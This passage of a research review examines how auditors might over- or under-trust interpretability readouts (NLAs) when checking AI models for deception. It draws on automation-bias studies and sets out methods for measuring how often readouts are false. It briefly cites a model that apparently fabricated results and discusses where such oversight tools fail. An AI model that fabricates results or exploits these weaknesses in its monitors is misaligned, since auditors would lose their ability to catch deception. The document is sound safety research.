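| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% among students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its false instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. The aid still helped overall, because its correct prompts added about 11 correct responses and its two kinds of failure removed about six.

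The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, so exaggerated trust did not cause their errors. The aid was right 94% of the time both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but the students guessed about 81% and 82%. Those who estimated more wrong instructions made fewer errors of commission (a correlation of −0.44). Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more (0.66), as did those who believed it made them more accurate (0.59). These correlations can't establish causation, because they come from 39 students and a questionnaire completed afterwards. The aid did improve accuracy on average, which makes it hard to talk people out of believing that it does.

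The participants were students doing a fast task for course credit, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not anyone responded. Auditors have far more time, so their error rates could be much lower. But like the students, they probably won't always check an aid's output, even when they can and know that the aid makes mistakes. This matters for the names, quotations and events in a readout, which an auditor can look up as easily as the students could glance at a gauge. If an audit report includes a false detail of this kind, the auditor has made an avoidable error, even if the readout captured the theme well.

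### Reporting a state and commanding an action

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared a status display, which reports aircraft icing, with a command display, which tells the pilot how to respond to it. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches on which they encountered icing. Nine had the status display, nine had the command display, and nine had no aid.

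Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, they did worse than the pilots with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The groups had only nine pilots each, so the size of the difference between the displays is uncertain. A plausible reason for the difference is that pilots with a status report still have to work out what to do, a step that a command removes. While working it out, they may notice that the report doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving.

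Raw readouts resemble status displays, since they describe an activation without recommending an action. But the human reviewers in the Mythos 5.1 assessment started from grouped findings instead. A summary such as "the model knowingly fabricates results" is much closer to a command, because only one response to it seems reasonable. Summarising also removes the invented names and garbled quotations that would have reminded the reader how unreliable the tool is, so the theme looks more trustworthy than it did in the raw readouts.

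The result for unfamiliar icing is a further warning. Pilots who did not know the condition well had the least knowledge to check a wrong display against. Auditors are in a similar position, because none of them has long experience of what a model's internals look like when it is lying.

### What false alarms and misses do to trust

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) uses two terms from the psychologist Joachim Meyer to describe how operators use alarms. Compliance is how the operator responds when an alarm sounds. Reliance, in this narrow sense, is how far the operator trusts the alarm's silence and attends to other things. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, and too much reliance leads to errors of omission.

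In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because people learn to doubt the alarm, while misses should reduce only reliance, because people learn to doubt that silence means nothing is wrong. Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students, who tracked a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid gave 32 false alarms but no misses, and a fourth group's gave 32 misses but no false alarms. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told each group which kind of mistake to expect.

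The results for misses fit the theory. Students whose aid missed failures responded to every alarm it gave, which was correct because its alarms were never false. They did not trust it when it gave no alarm, and they caught about 95% of the failures it missed. Skitka's students, whose aid rarely missed anything, caught only 59%. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that people catch more of an aid's misses when it misses things often.

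False alarms did more harm than the theory predicts. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet even on trials with no alarm and no failure, they tracked the target significantly worse than the students with a perfect aid, so they must have kept checking the gauge. False alarms had therefore reduced their trust in the aid when it was silent as well as when it sounded an alarm. Despite checking the gauge, they still accepted 35% of the false alarms.

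These students were also the worst at telling failures from normal readings. Their score on the usual measure, *d′*, was 2.0, compared with 2.6 for the students whose aid missed failures and 3.0 for those with no aid (higher is more accurate). The difference between the last two groups was not significant, but with only seven or eight students in each group, that isn't good evidence that misses are harmless.

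A verbalizer writes something for every activation it receives, so for an auditor, silence means that a particular kind of phrase is missing from a page of other claims, many of them false. If auditors react as these students did, the constant false details will make them doubt correct themes and hesitate to treat innocent-looking readouts as reassurance. Doubting a correct theme could lead them to approve a deceptive model. Their hesitation about innocent-looking readouts would protect them from errors of omission, but it would take time away from other work.

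How obvious an aid's errors are may matter as much as how many it makes. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people's dependence on an aid may change with how noticeable its mistakes are. If so, auditors will judge an interpretability tool mostly by its errors about names and quotations, which are easy to spot but may be a poor guide to how often it is wrong about knowledge or intent.

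### How accurate an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared aided and unaided performance across published experiments and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one when its accuracy is below about 70%. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75%, and add that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

Researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) repeated the synthesis with stricter methods. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) estimated a crossover of 65% from 12 studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%, so an aid that is right half the time could help or harm. They also looked for a cutoff in the share of alerts that are valid, the figure an operator notices most, but found none.

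A little algebra explains why no single threshold is likely to fit every task. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the aid is right, *g* the gain in the user's accuracy in those cases, and *l* the loss when the aid is wrong. The aid breaks even when the gains and losses cancel:

$$r\,g = (1-r)\,l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r^{*} = \frac{l}{g+l}$$

In the experiment with 80 students, a correct prompt from the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points and a failure lowered it by about 52, so the aid would have had to be right about 80% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. This assumes that the students would have followed a less accurate aid just as often, but they would probably have followed it less.

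If a user adopts everything the aid suggests and would be right a share *u* of the time alone, then *g* = 1 − *u*, *l* = *u*, and the threshold is *u*. The aid helps this user whenever it is more accurate than they are. An auditor who gets nearly every plain fact right by reading the transcript can only lose accuracy by taking facts from readouts. An auditor who has to guess whether the model knew its results were false would gain from any tool that beats guessing. The threshold is therefore lowest for claims about cognition, whose accuracy nobody has measured. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not in a release decision.

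Two of Wickens and Dixon's conditions for including a study further limit what their 70% figure can tell auditors. Users had to have access to all the raw data, including everything the aid used, whereas a verbalizer is attractive because it works from activations that auditors cannot read. Users also had to know, from training or a warning, that the aid made mistakes. The figure therefore describes people who knew about the errors and could have caught them. People who can't check the advice might need a more reliable aid, because wrong advice would do them more harm, or a less reliable one might be enough, because they would perform worse without it.

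Whether an aid falls above or below the threshold can also depend on which outputs are counted. Rein and colleagues examined whether the FAA's Conflict Probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close, was accurate enough to give to more controllers. Most pairs of aircraft are never in danger, and the software correctly raises no alarm about them. The software's accuracy was above the researchers' confidence interval when they counted a large set of these easy cases as successes, and below it when they counted none. They concluded that a correct output should raise an accuracy score only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information.

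Readouts present the same difficulty in an extreme form. The four public NLAs that Lek and colleagues tested fall far below the threshold when scored on their individual assertions, so they should do more harm than good, but they exceed every published estimate of the threshold when scored on how well a reader could answer questions about topic, sentiment and tense. The low score matters to an auditor who wants to quote a name, and the high one to an auditor who wants to know what a conversation was about. Neither score measures whether the model knew that it was lying.

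### False alerts in air traffic control

Laboratory experiments last an hour or two, and few participants have a career at stake, whereas air traffic controllers work for years with an alarm that is often wrong. This alarm, the conflict alert, warns them that two aircraft may lose their required separation within the next two or three minutes. If frequent false alarms make people stop responding to alarms, these controllers should have learned to ignore the conflict alert.

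*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which used FAA data on conflict alerts and other warnings, found that controllers did not respond to most of them. This could mean that false alarms had taught controllers to ignore alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in centres handling high-altitude traffic and 44% of those near airports were nuisance alerts. These estimates are hard to use as evidence of whether false alarms lead controllers to ignore real ones, because they were based partly on whether and when controllers responded. A real conflict that a controller wrongly ignored could have been counted as a nuisance.

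In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem by using recorded aircraft tracks to decide which alerts were true. Of the 495 alerts they examined, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. If controllers had learned to ignore the alarm, those at centres with more false alerts should have left more true alerts unanswered or responded to them later. Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

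This result is good news about experts, but it has limits. The comparison covers only five centres, according to the conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), so it could easily have missed a modest effect. False alerts were also far from universal at those centres. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined a West African system in which experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, so a controller who ignored every alert would have been wrong at most twice. The American result doesn't show how controllers behave at that extreme, and it would be surprising if they still took each alert seriously.

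Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alerting algorithm needed no substantial change. But the FAA has long wanted fewer nuisance alerts, and its *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation of alerts with a shorter look-ahead time. Shortening the look-ahead should remove some alerts about aircraft that would have turned in time anyway, but it also gives controllers less time to respond to real danger. Auditors face a similar choice when they decide how many suspicious phrases a readout must contain before someone investigates.

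Controllers probably coped because they did not depend on the alert. They watched the same traffic on radar and could often see both when a conflict was developing and why an alarm was false. Dixon's students had to work out each reading from a confusing gauge. An auditor with the transcript open is in the controllers' position for the part of a readout that can be checked against it, and should be able to tolerate many false details there without missing a correct theme.

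When the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system to warn them but complied less with its warnings. Claims about cognition are harder to picture than flight paths, so auditors may make the same mistake of waiting for a readout to raise a suspicion and then doubting the readout.

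## Whether explanations help experts catch wrong advice

The false engine fire alert gave pilots a conclusion without reasons. A readout looks more like an explanation, because it describes in English what the target model was computing. People who can see the reasons for advice should be better at noticing when those reasons are bad. But an explanation could also just make advice more convincing, whether or not the advice is right.

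Overall accuracy can't separate these two effects. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that the advice is right in a share *r* of cases. If adding an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by Δ<sub>R</sub> and acceptance of wrong advice by Δ<sub>W</sub>, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = r\,\Delta_R - (1-r)\,\Delta_W$$

An explanation that makes people more discerning leads them to accept right advice more often (Δ<sub>R</sub> > 0) and wrong advice less often (Δ<sub>W</sub> < 0). An explanation that only persuades increases acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount Δ, so accuracy changes by (2*r* − 1)Δ, which is a gain whenever the advice is right more than half the time. If the advice is right 80% of the time, an explanation that makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice raises accuracy by 6 points without making them better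 at spotting mistakes.

### Explanations that make all advice more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that explanations had improved people's accuracy in earlier studies, but the AI alone was even more accurate, so people would have done better by always following its advice. They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test.

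On beer reviews, participants who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence were 89% accurate, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The logic questions are the closest to readouts because their explanations were short written arguments. The researchers wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at a similar length, so participants read a competent argument for the wrong answer whenever the AI recommended one. Verbalizers also write true and false claims in the same fluent style.

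Book reviews were an exception. For these, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned the correct answer after each review, so obvious mistakes could teach them to rely on the AI less. One participant reported giving up on its advice after two wrong answers.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of explanation in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person did this both with and without an AI that was right on 10 of every 12 images, some starting with the AI and others without it. The table shows how the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

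| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of influential areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations still gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, because the AI was usually right. If people had responded the same way to a less accurate AI, showing the prediction alone would have been the better choice once accuracy fell below about 58%. Most individual claims in readouts are wrong, so an auditor who treated them as these participants treated their explanations would be hurt more than helped.

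The misleading explanations applied real diagnostic criteria to features that were ambiguous or only partly present, and rarely contained anything invented. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, as the phrase "inventing a narrative" is.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming skin diseases and found them resistant to wrong advice. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not significant. With explanations, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. This is encouraging, but without AI the physicians' first diagnosis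 was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

### Explanations that revealed the error

An explanation is most likely to help when it clearly shows that the advice has a bad basis. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized study published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician saw some predictions from a sound AI model and some from a systematically biased one. About half also saw images highlighting what the model had used.

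The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanation images revealed the bias by showing the model attending to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them.

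The difference of about 2 points was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations could therefore have undone more than half of the harm, or none of it. But a clinician who understood that the model was diagnosing lungs from bones should have ignored its advice, and the remaining loss suggests that many didn't. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which heat maps also added little. AI predictions raised the surgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%.

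*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found that data scientists, whose work is closer to an auditor's, misread tools made for them. The researchers gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, along with charts from one of two popular interpretability tools. They built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age.

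Participants noticed 2.5 problems on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing one. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important factors appeared the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few voiced suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Only 18.3% of all participants rated its readiness low. No more than 6% could accurately explain what the scores on any of the charts meant.

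More experienced participants rated readiness lower, so expertise probably helps. But participants' doubts often didn't affect their recommendations. An auditor could similarly find a readout odd and still approve the model, unless someone turns the oddity into a question that needs an answer.

### Longer explanations and fluent prose

Prose can raise people's confidence without adding evidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. They measured how well participants told right answers from wrong ones by calculating the probability that a random right answer received a higher estimate than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

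People who read the model's ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The model's internal confidence, which they could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. That internal confidence therefore contained information about the model's reliability that its explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare answer and a statement of certainty. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers analysed only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the model's reliability better.

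Most of these participants lacked specialist knowledge of the questions. Auditors have the same disadvantage with claims about cognition, where they have little evidence beyond the text itself. An NLA's verbalizer is also unlikely to write "I am not sure", since its training does little to encourage this. Šekrst and Geld warn that readers can mistake fluent readouts for accurate ones.

Some 2026 studies come closer to verbalizers because they use language models to put interpretability results into words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding prose to interpretability charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26, but these ratings don't measure actual understanding. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such narratives act as "trust heuristics", or shortcuts to trust, rather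 than as decision aids. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about superfluous material in explanations, from an experiment with 83 online participants.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can make people more discerning under the right conditions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people follow wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. A simple version of the argument is that someone checks advice when

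$$q\,v > c$$

where *c* is the effort of checking, *v* is the value of avoiding a mistake, and *q* is the chance that a check will expose one. An explanation can help by lowering *c*. It won't help if reading it takes as much work as solving the problem.

One study used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch wrong advice. Participants chose which of four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

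The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where people struggled to find the way unaided, but not in the small or medium ones. The same route written out as "left, up, right" did no better than giving no explanation. When the researchers turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Offering 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

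An auditor could get the same benefit for checkable claims if the tool displayed each one beside the passage that should support it. No passage in the transcript can show that a claim about cognition is wrong, so *q* is zero for that check however little effort it takes. In line with this, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's finding that explanations help only when users can verify the answer.

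The NLA's own reconstruction score can't replace a direct check of each claim, because it hardly changes when one claim is false. In Denamganaï's test, one fluent but false claim increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle, by only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of a different activation.

Written explanations helped experts in one medical experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists can check each step against the images and what they know about the disease, so the result fits the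 idea that explanations help when people can check them.

However, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not, so better diagnoses could account for some of the 7.2 points. The advantage over the plain diagnosis was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the physicians.

Showing people the case against an answer as well as the case for it may also help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was very high when people saw an explanation supporting the answer, and lowest when they saw the answer's merits and flaws, though each condition had only 25 participants. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw arguments about five competing diagnoses did no better than those without AI, but GPT-4's first choice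 was also less accurate in that format. An auditor could at least write down the most plausible innocent explanation for an incriminating readout before accepting it.

### How far the findings carry over to AI auditors

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference, on average, to how well people and AI performed together. It mattered much more whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

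In one set of experiments in the review, the AI was 73% accurate both at classifying birds and at identifying fake hotel reviews. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help. People identifying fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with help, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

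If so, auditors will probably use readouts well for facts about the transcript, which they can establish better than the tool can, and badly for claims about cognition. But the analysis excluded tasks that people cannot attempt alone, and nobody can read an activation without a tool. The analysis therefore provides little direct evidence on claims about cognition, which matter most.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how often human auditors accept false readouts or reject true ones. The auditors in Anthropic's hidden-motive exercise were AI agents, Denamganaï's comparisons used a reconstructor as the judge, and Bazzani and Mossing tested what NLAs can reveal rather than how people interpret it. For now, estimates have to come from studies of clinicians, pilots and online volunteers, whose circumstances differ from an auditor's in several ways.

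Auditors get much less feedback than Bansal and colleagues' participants, who saw the right answer within seconds, or physicians, many of whose diagnoses are eventually settled by a biopsy. An auditor may never learn whether a model knew that its results were false. Šekrst and Geld observe that people earn trust as informants by building a track record, which a verbalizer lacks. Any such record could also quickly become outdated, since Bazzani and Mossing found that extended training can worsen an NLA's performance on some auditing tests. Auditors' mistakes are therefore likely to last longer than those in the experiments, although feedback does not always correct mistakes either, as shown by the physicians who kept believing in meaningless drug-sensitivity labels.

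The problems auditors look for may also be much rarer than melanoma was in the melanoma study, where half of the images showed it. Deliberate deception might appear in only a few of many thousands of transcripts. Further checking after an innocent-looking readout would then very rarely uncover anything, so *q* in the inequality is small. Incriminating readouts, however, are unusual enough to attract attention. Rarity should therefore increase errors of omission more than errors of commission. The serious harm that could follow from releasing a dangerous model raises *v*, which favors more checking, but only if auditors still have that harm in mind when they read their thousandth harmless readout.

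Auditors can spend hours on an important finding, while Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 17 seconds on a review and a minute on a logic question. The extra time will help more with names and quotations, which an auditor can look up, than with claims about cognition. But Kaur and colleagues' survey took participants about 44 minutes on average, and most still misunderstood the charts.

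Commercial pressure is harder to allow for, because none of these experiments included it. The data scientists leaned towards deployment even though they had nothing to gain from it, and staff auditors at a company with a launch date could lean further. The bonus in the maze experiment did not create this pressure, because participants earned it for answering correctly rather than for reaching a particular conclusion. Auditors under commercial pressure can justify dismissing any incriminating readout because the tool is known to confabulate, and they may be less sceptical of reassuring ones. Outside evaluators who build their reputations by finding problems could lean the other way.

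Pilots and radiologists mostly feel pressure to be cautious, because ignoring a fire or tumour can kill someone and end a career. Studies of them may therefore overstate how often a company's own auditors will act on a false alarm, and understate how often they will explain away a true one.

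## Measuring how often readouts are wrong

Measuring how often readouts are false is easier than measuring how people respond to them, at least for checkable claims, because an auditor can compare those claims with the text the target model was processing. The auditor can then estimate an error rate for the specific tool and kind of transcript under audit.

### Judging a readout claim by claim

Few readouts are entirely true or false, so the auditor splits each one into statements that can be true or false on their own and counts those. A judge, usually another language model, compares each statement with the text up to the token that the activation came from. The judge ignores later text because the target model had not processed it yet.

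Lek and colleagues have the judge call a claim supported if the text states or reasonably implies it, contradicted if the text is incompatible with it, and unsupported if the text does neither. For the first two verdicts the judge must quote the passage it relied on, which makes them easy to check. The error rate is then

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{unsupported} + \text{contradicted}}{\text{supported} + \text{unsupported} + \text{contradicted}}$$

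The judge excludes predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation from the formula. In the Mythos 5.1 readout, it would count "never actually ran it in the session" as supported but exclude the suggestion that the model knew this.

The last step is to sort claims by how specific they are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues distinguish themes ("content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records"), named entities (a Korean historical figure called Jungjong) and details such as alleged quotations. A single error rate would otherwise combine claims that an auditor might use with claims that nobody should use.

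### Current error rates

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on general text, with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge. The text supported about 64% of thematic claims, 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about details. Even thematic claims were wrong or unsupported about a third of the time, which is a caveat to any advice to read for themes.

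Lek and colleagues measured higher rates and did not separate themes from details. The table shows the percentage of claims that were unsupported or contradicted for three groups of NLAs: those Anthropic released for open models, those Lek and colleagues trained with the same recipe, and those they trained with a modified recipe called Flow-NLA.

| Target model | Released NLA | Same recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
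|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA rewards the verbalizer for text that helps a second model remove noise from the activation, rather than text that helps it predict the activation in one step. It had the lowest rate of unsupported claims wherever Lek and colleagues tested it, but most of its claims were still unsupported.

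An "unsupported" claim can still be true of the activation. One Opus 4.6 readout mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source, when the passage was about Korean historical records but never named that source. A model reading such a passage may well represent the source internally, in which case the readout describes the activation correctly even though it is wrong about the text. The published rates therefore probably overstate how often readouts misdescribe activations, by an unknown amount, but they don't overstate the risk of quoting a readout as a record of the transcript.

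### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap between the 64% for Opus 4.6 and the 7% implied for Qwen2.5-7B could come from how the researchers counted, so an auditor can't conclude from these figures that one tool is nine times as reliable as the other.

The overall support rate depends heavily on the mix of claims. Suppose a tool has the Opus 4.6 support rate for each type of claim. If 20% of its claims are thematic, 30% concern entities and 50% are details, the text supports 33% of them overall. If 60% are thematic, 20% concern entities and 20% are details, the text supports 49%. A verbalizer could raise its overall score this much just by writing vaguer sentences.

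The judge also makes mistakes. If *p* is the true share of false claims, *t* the share of false claims that the judge rejects, and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects, then the judge rejects a share

$$o = t\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{o - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose a judge rejects 95% of false claims and wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of true ones. If it rejects 80% of all claims, the true error rate is 82% when *f* is 10% and 77% when *f* is 30%, so *f* makes little difference. But if it rejects 36% of thematic claims, as Haiku 4.5 did, the true error rate is 31% when *f* is 10% and only 9% when *f* is 30%. The judge's errors therefore matter most for thematic claims, which are the ones auditors most want to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their judge as generally reliable but prone to some miscategorisation, and Lek and colleagues list their reliance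 on automated judges as a limitation.

Auditors can fix this by having people grade a sample of the same claims and estimating *t* and *f* from the disagreements. Two members of Fraser-Taliente's team did a similar check on a different grader, which looked for signs that a model knew it was being tested. They graded 186 readouts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. Grading that many is a reasonable amount of work for an audit, but overall agreement can be high even when the grader is often wrong on the rarer verdict.

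Some of the variation is real. The same judge scored every NLA in the table on the same texts, and the released NLAs for the two largest models had the lowest error rates. The models also come from different families, so size may not be the cause. The error rates of the two Qwen2.5-7B NLAs trained with the same basic recipe differed by nine percentage points. Lek and colleagues used a different model to write the warm-start summaries and kept the checkpoint that scored best on usefulness, and either choice might explain the difference. An auditor can't assume that a published rate applies to another training run, even for the same target model.

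### Claims that recur across tokens

An auditor who knows the error rate for a type of claim can refine that estimate for a particular claim by checking whether it also appears in readouts from nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced readouts for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier readouts contained each claim from the final one. True claims recurred more often than false ones, plausibly because the subject of a passage stays in the activations from one token to the next, while the verbalizer generates false details, such as a surname, anew each time.

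The verbalizer's habits can also recur, so it helps to count comparable claims that should not appear. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The researchers searched the readouts from five such transcripts for the names of languages. The language the model was about to use appeared persistently, well before the model switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the verbalizer had a habit of mentioning foreign languages, those other counts should have risen too.

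How strongly repetition across readouts supports a claim will vary between tools. An auditor can measure this by grouping the claims in their own sample by how many readouts they appear in, then calculating what share of each group the text supports. Without those figures, repetition is a reason to look further but has no definite weight.

### What the reconstruction score can certify

Judging readouts claim by claim is slow. Every NLA readout already comes with a score for how closely the reconstructor recovers the activation from it, and using that score instead would save auditors time if it could replace the judging.

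A higher reconstruction score during training has not meant more accurate text. In the three models that Lek and colleagues retrained, the fraction of variance explained correlated with an index of defects at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90, although the index also counts faults of writing. The score is also an unreliable way to rank tools by how informative they are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the Opus 4.6 NLA reconstructed activations less well than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet did best on four of five tests of how informative the readouts were.

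In an experiment that Lek and colleagues cite, researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. For one, Claude wrote the usual warm-start descriptions of each text. For the other, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false, so a page about Latin American textiles, for example, was described as an account of Portuguese fishing villages. After the same reinforcement learning, the normal NLA explained 70% of the variance and the one that started from falsehoods explained 68%. A lenient judge that gave partial credit rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as plausible and 0.7% of the other's. An auditor who saw only the reconstruction scores would have thought the two tools nearly equivalent.

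The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly and stayed near its subject, which may be all the reconstructor needs. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. It also showed some resistance to bad starting texts. When Claude added a sentence to every description saying that Carthage must be destroyed, reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping reconstruction. Training seems to remove useless text quickly but keep false text that helps reconstruction.

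Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined single claims. He rescaled the similarity between the true and reconstructed activations so that 0 is the level for mismatched pairs and 1 is perfect, and called the result *r̃*. He then changed one claim *c* in a readout *z* to a false alternative, left the rest alone, and measured the drop:

$$\Delta(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z \text{ with } c \text{ flipped})$$

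Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, meaning that the reconstruction depends on the claim. The readouts from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA scored 0.84 on average. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at his loosest threshold, 2.1% at the middle one and 1.6% at the strictest.

The 2% figure estimates how many specific claims the score could support. The other 98% were not necessarily false, since a true claim can be ungrounded if the reconstructor doesn't use it. Dingeto also stresses that 2% is a lower bound, because reconstruction is not very sensitive. In a control, a related test recovered a topic that the activation was known to encode only 28% of the time. If flips also detected only 28% of grounded claims, the true share would be roughly 7.5%, which is still small.

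The test's result depends heavily on the quality of the edits. With one editing model, only 68.4% of the edits changed a single claim and nothing else. The others rewrote too much, which inflated the measured share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The published figures use a different editor, which made valid edits 99.3% of the time. Anyone who repeats the test should inspect a sample of edits before trusting the result.

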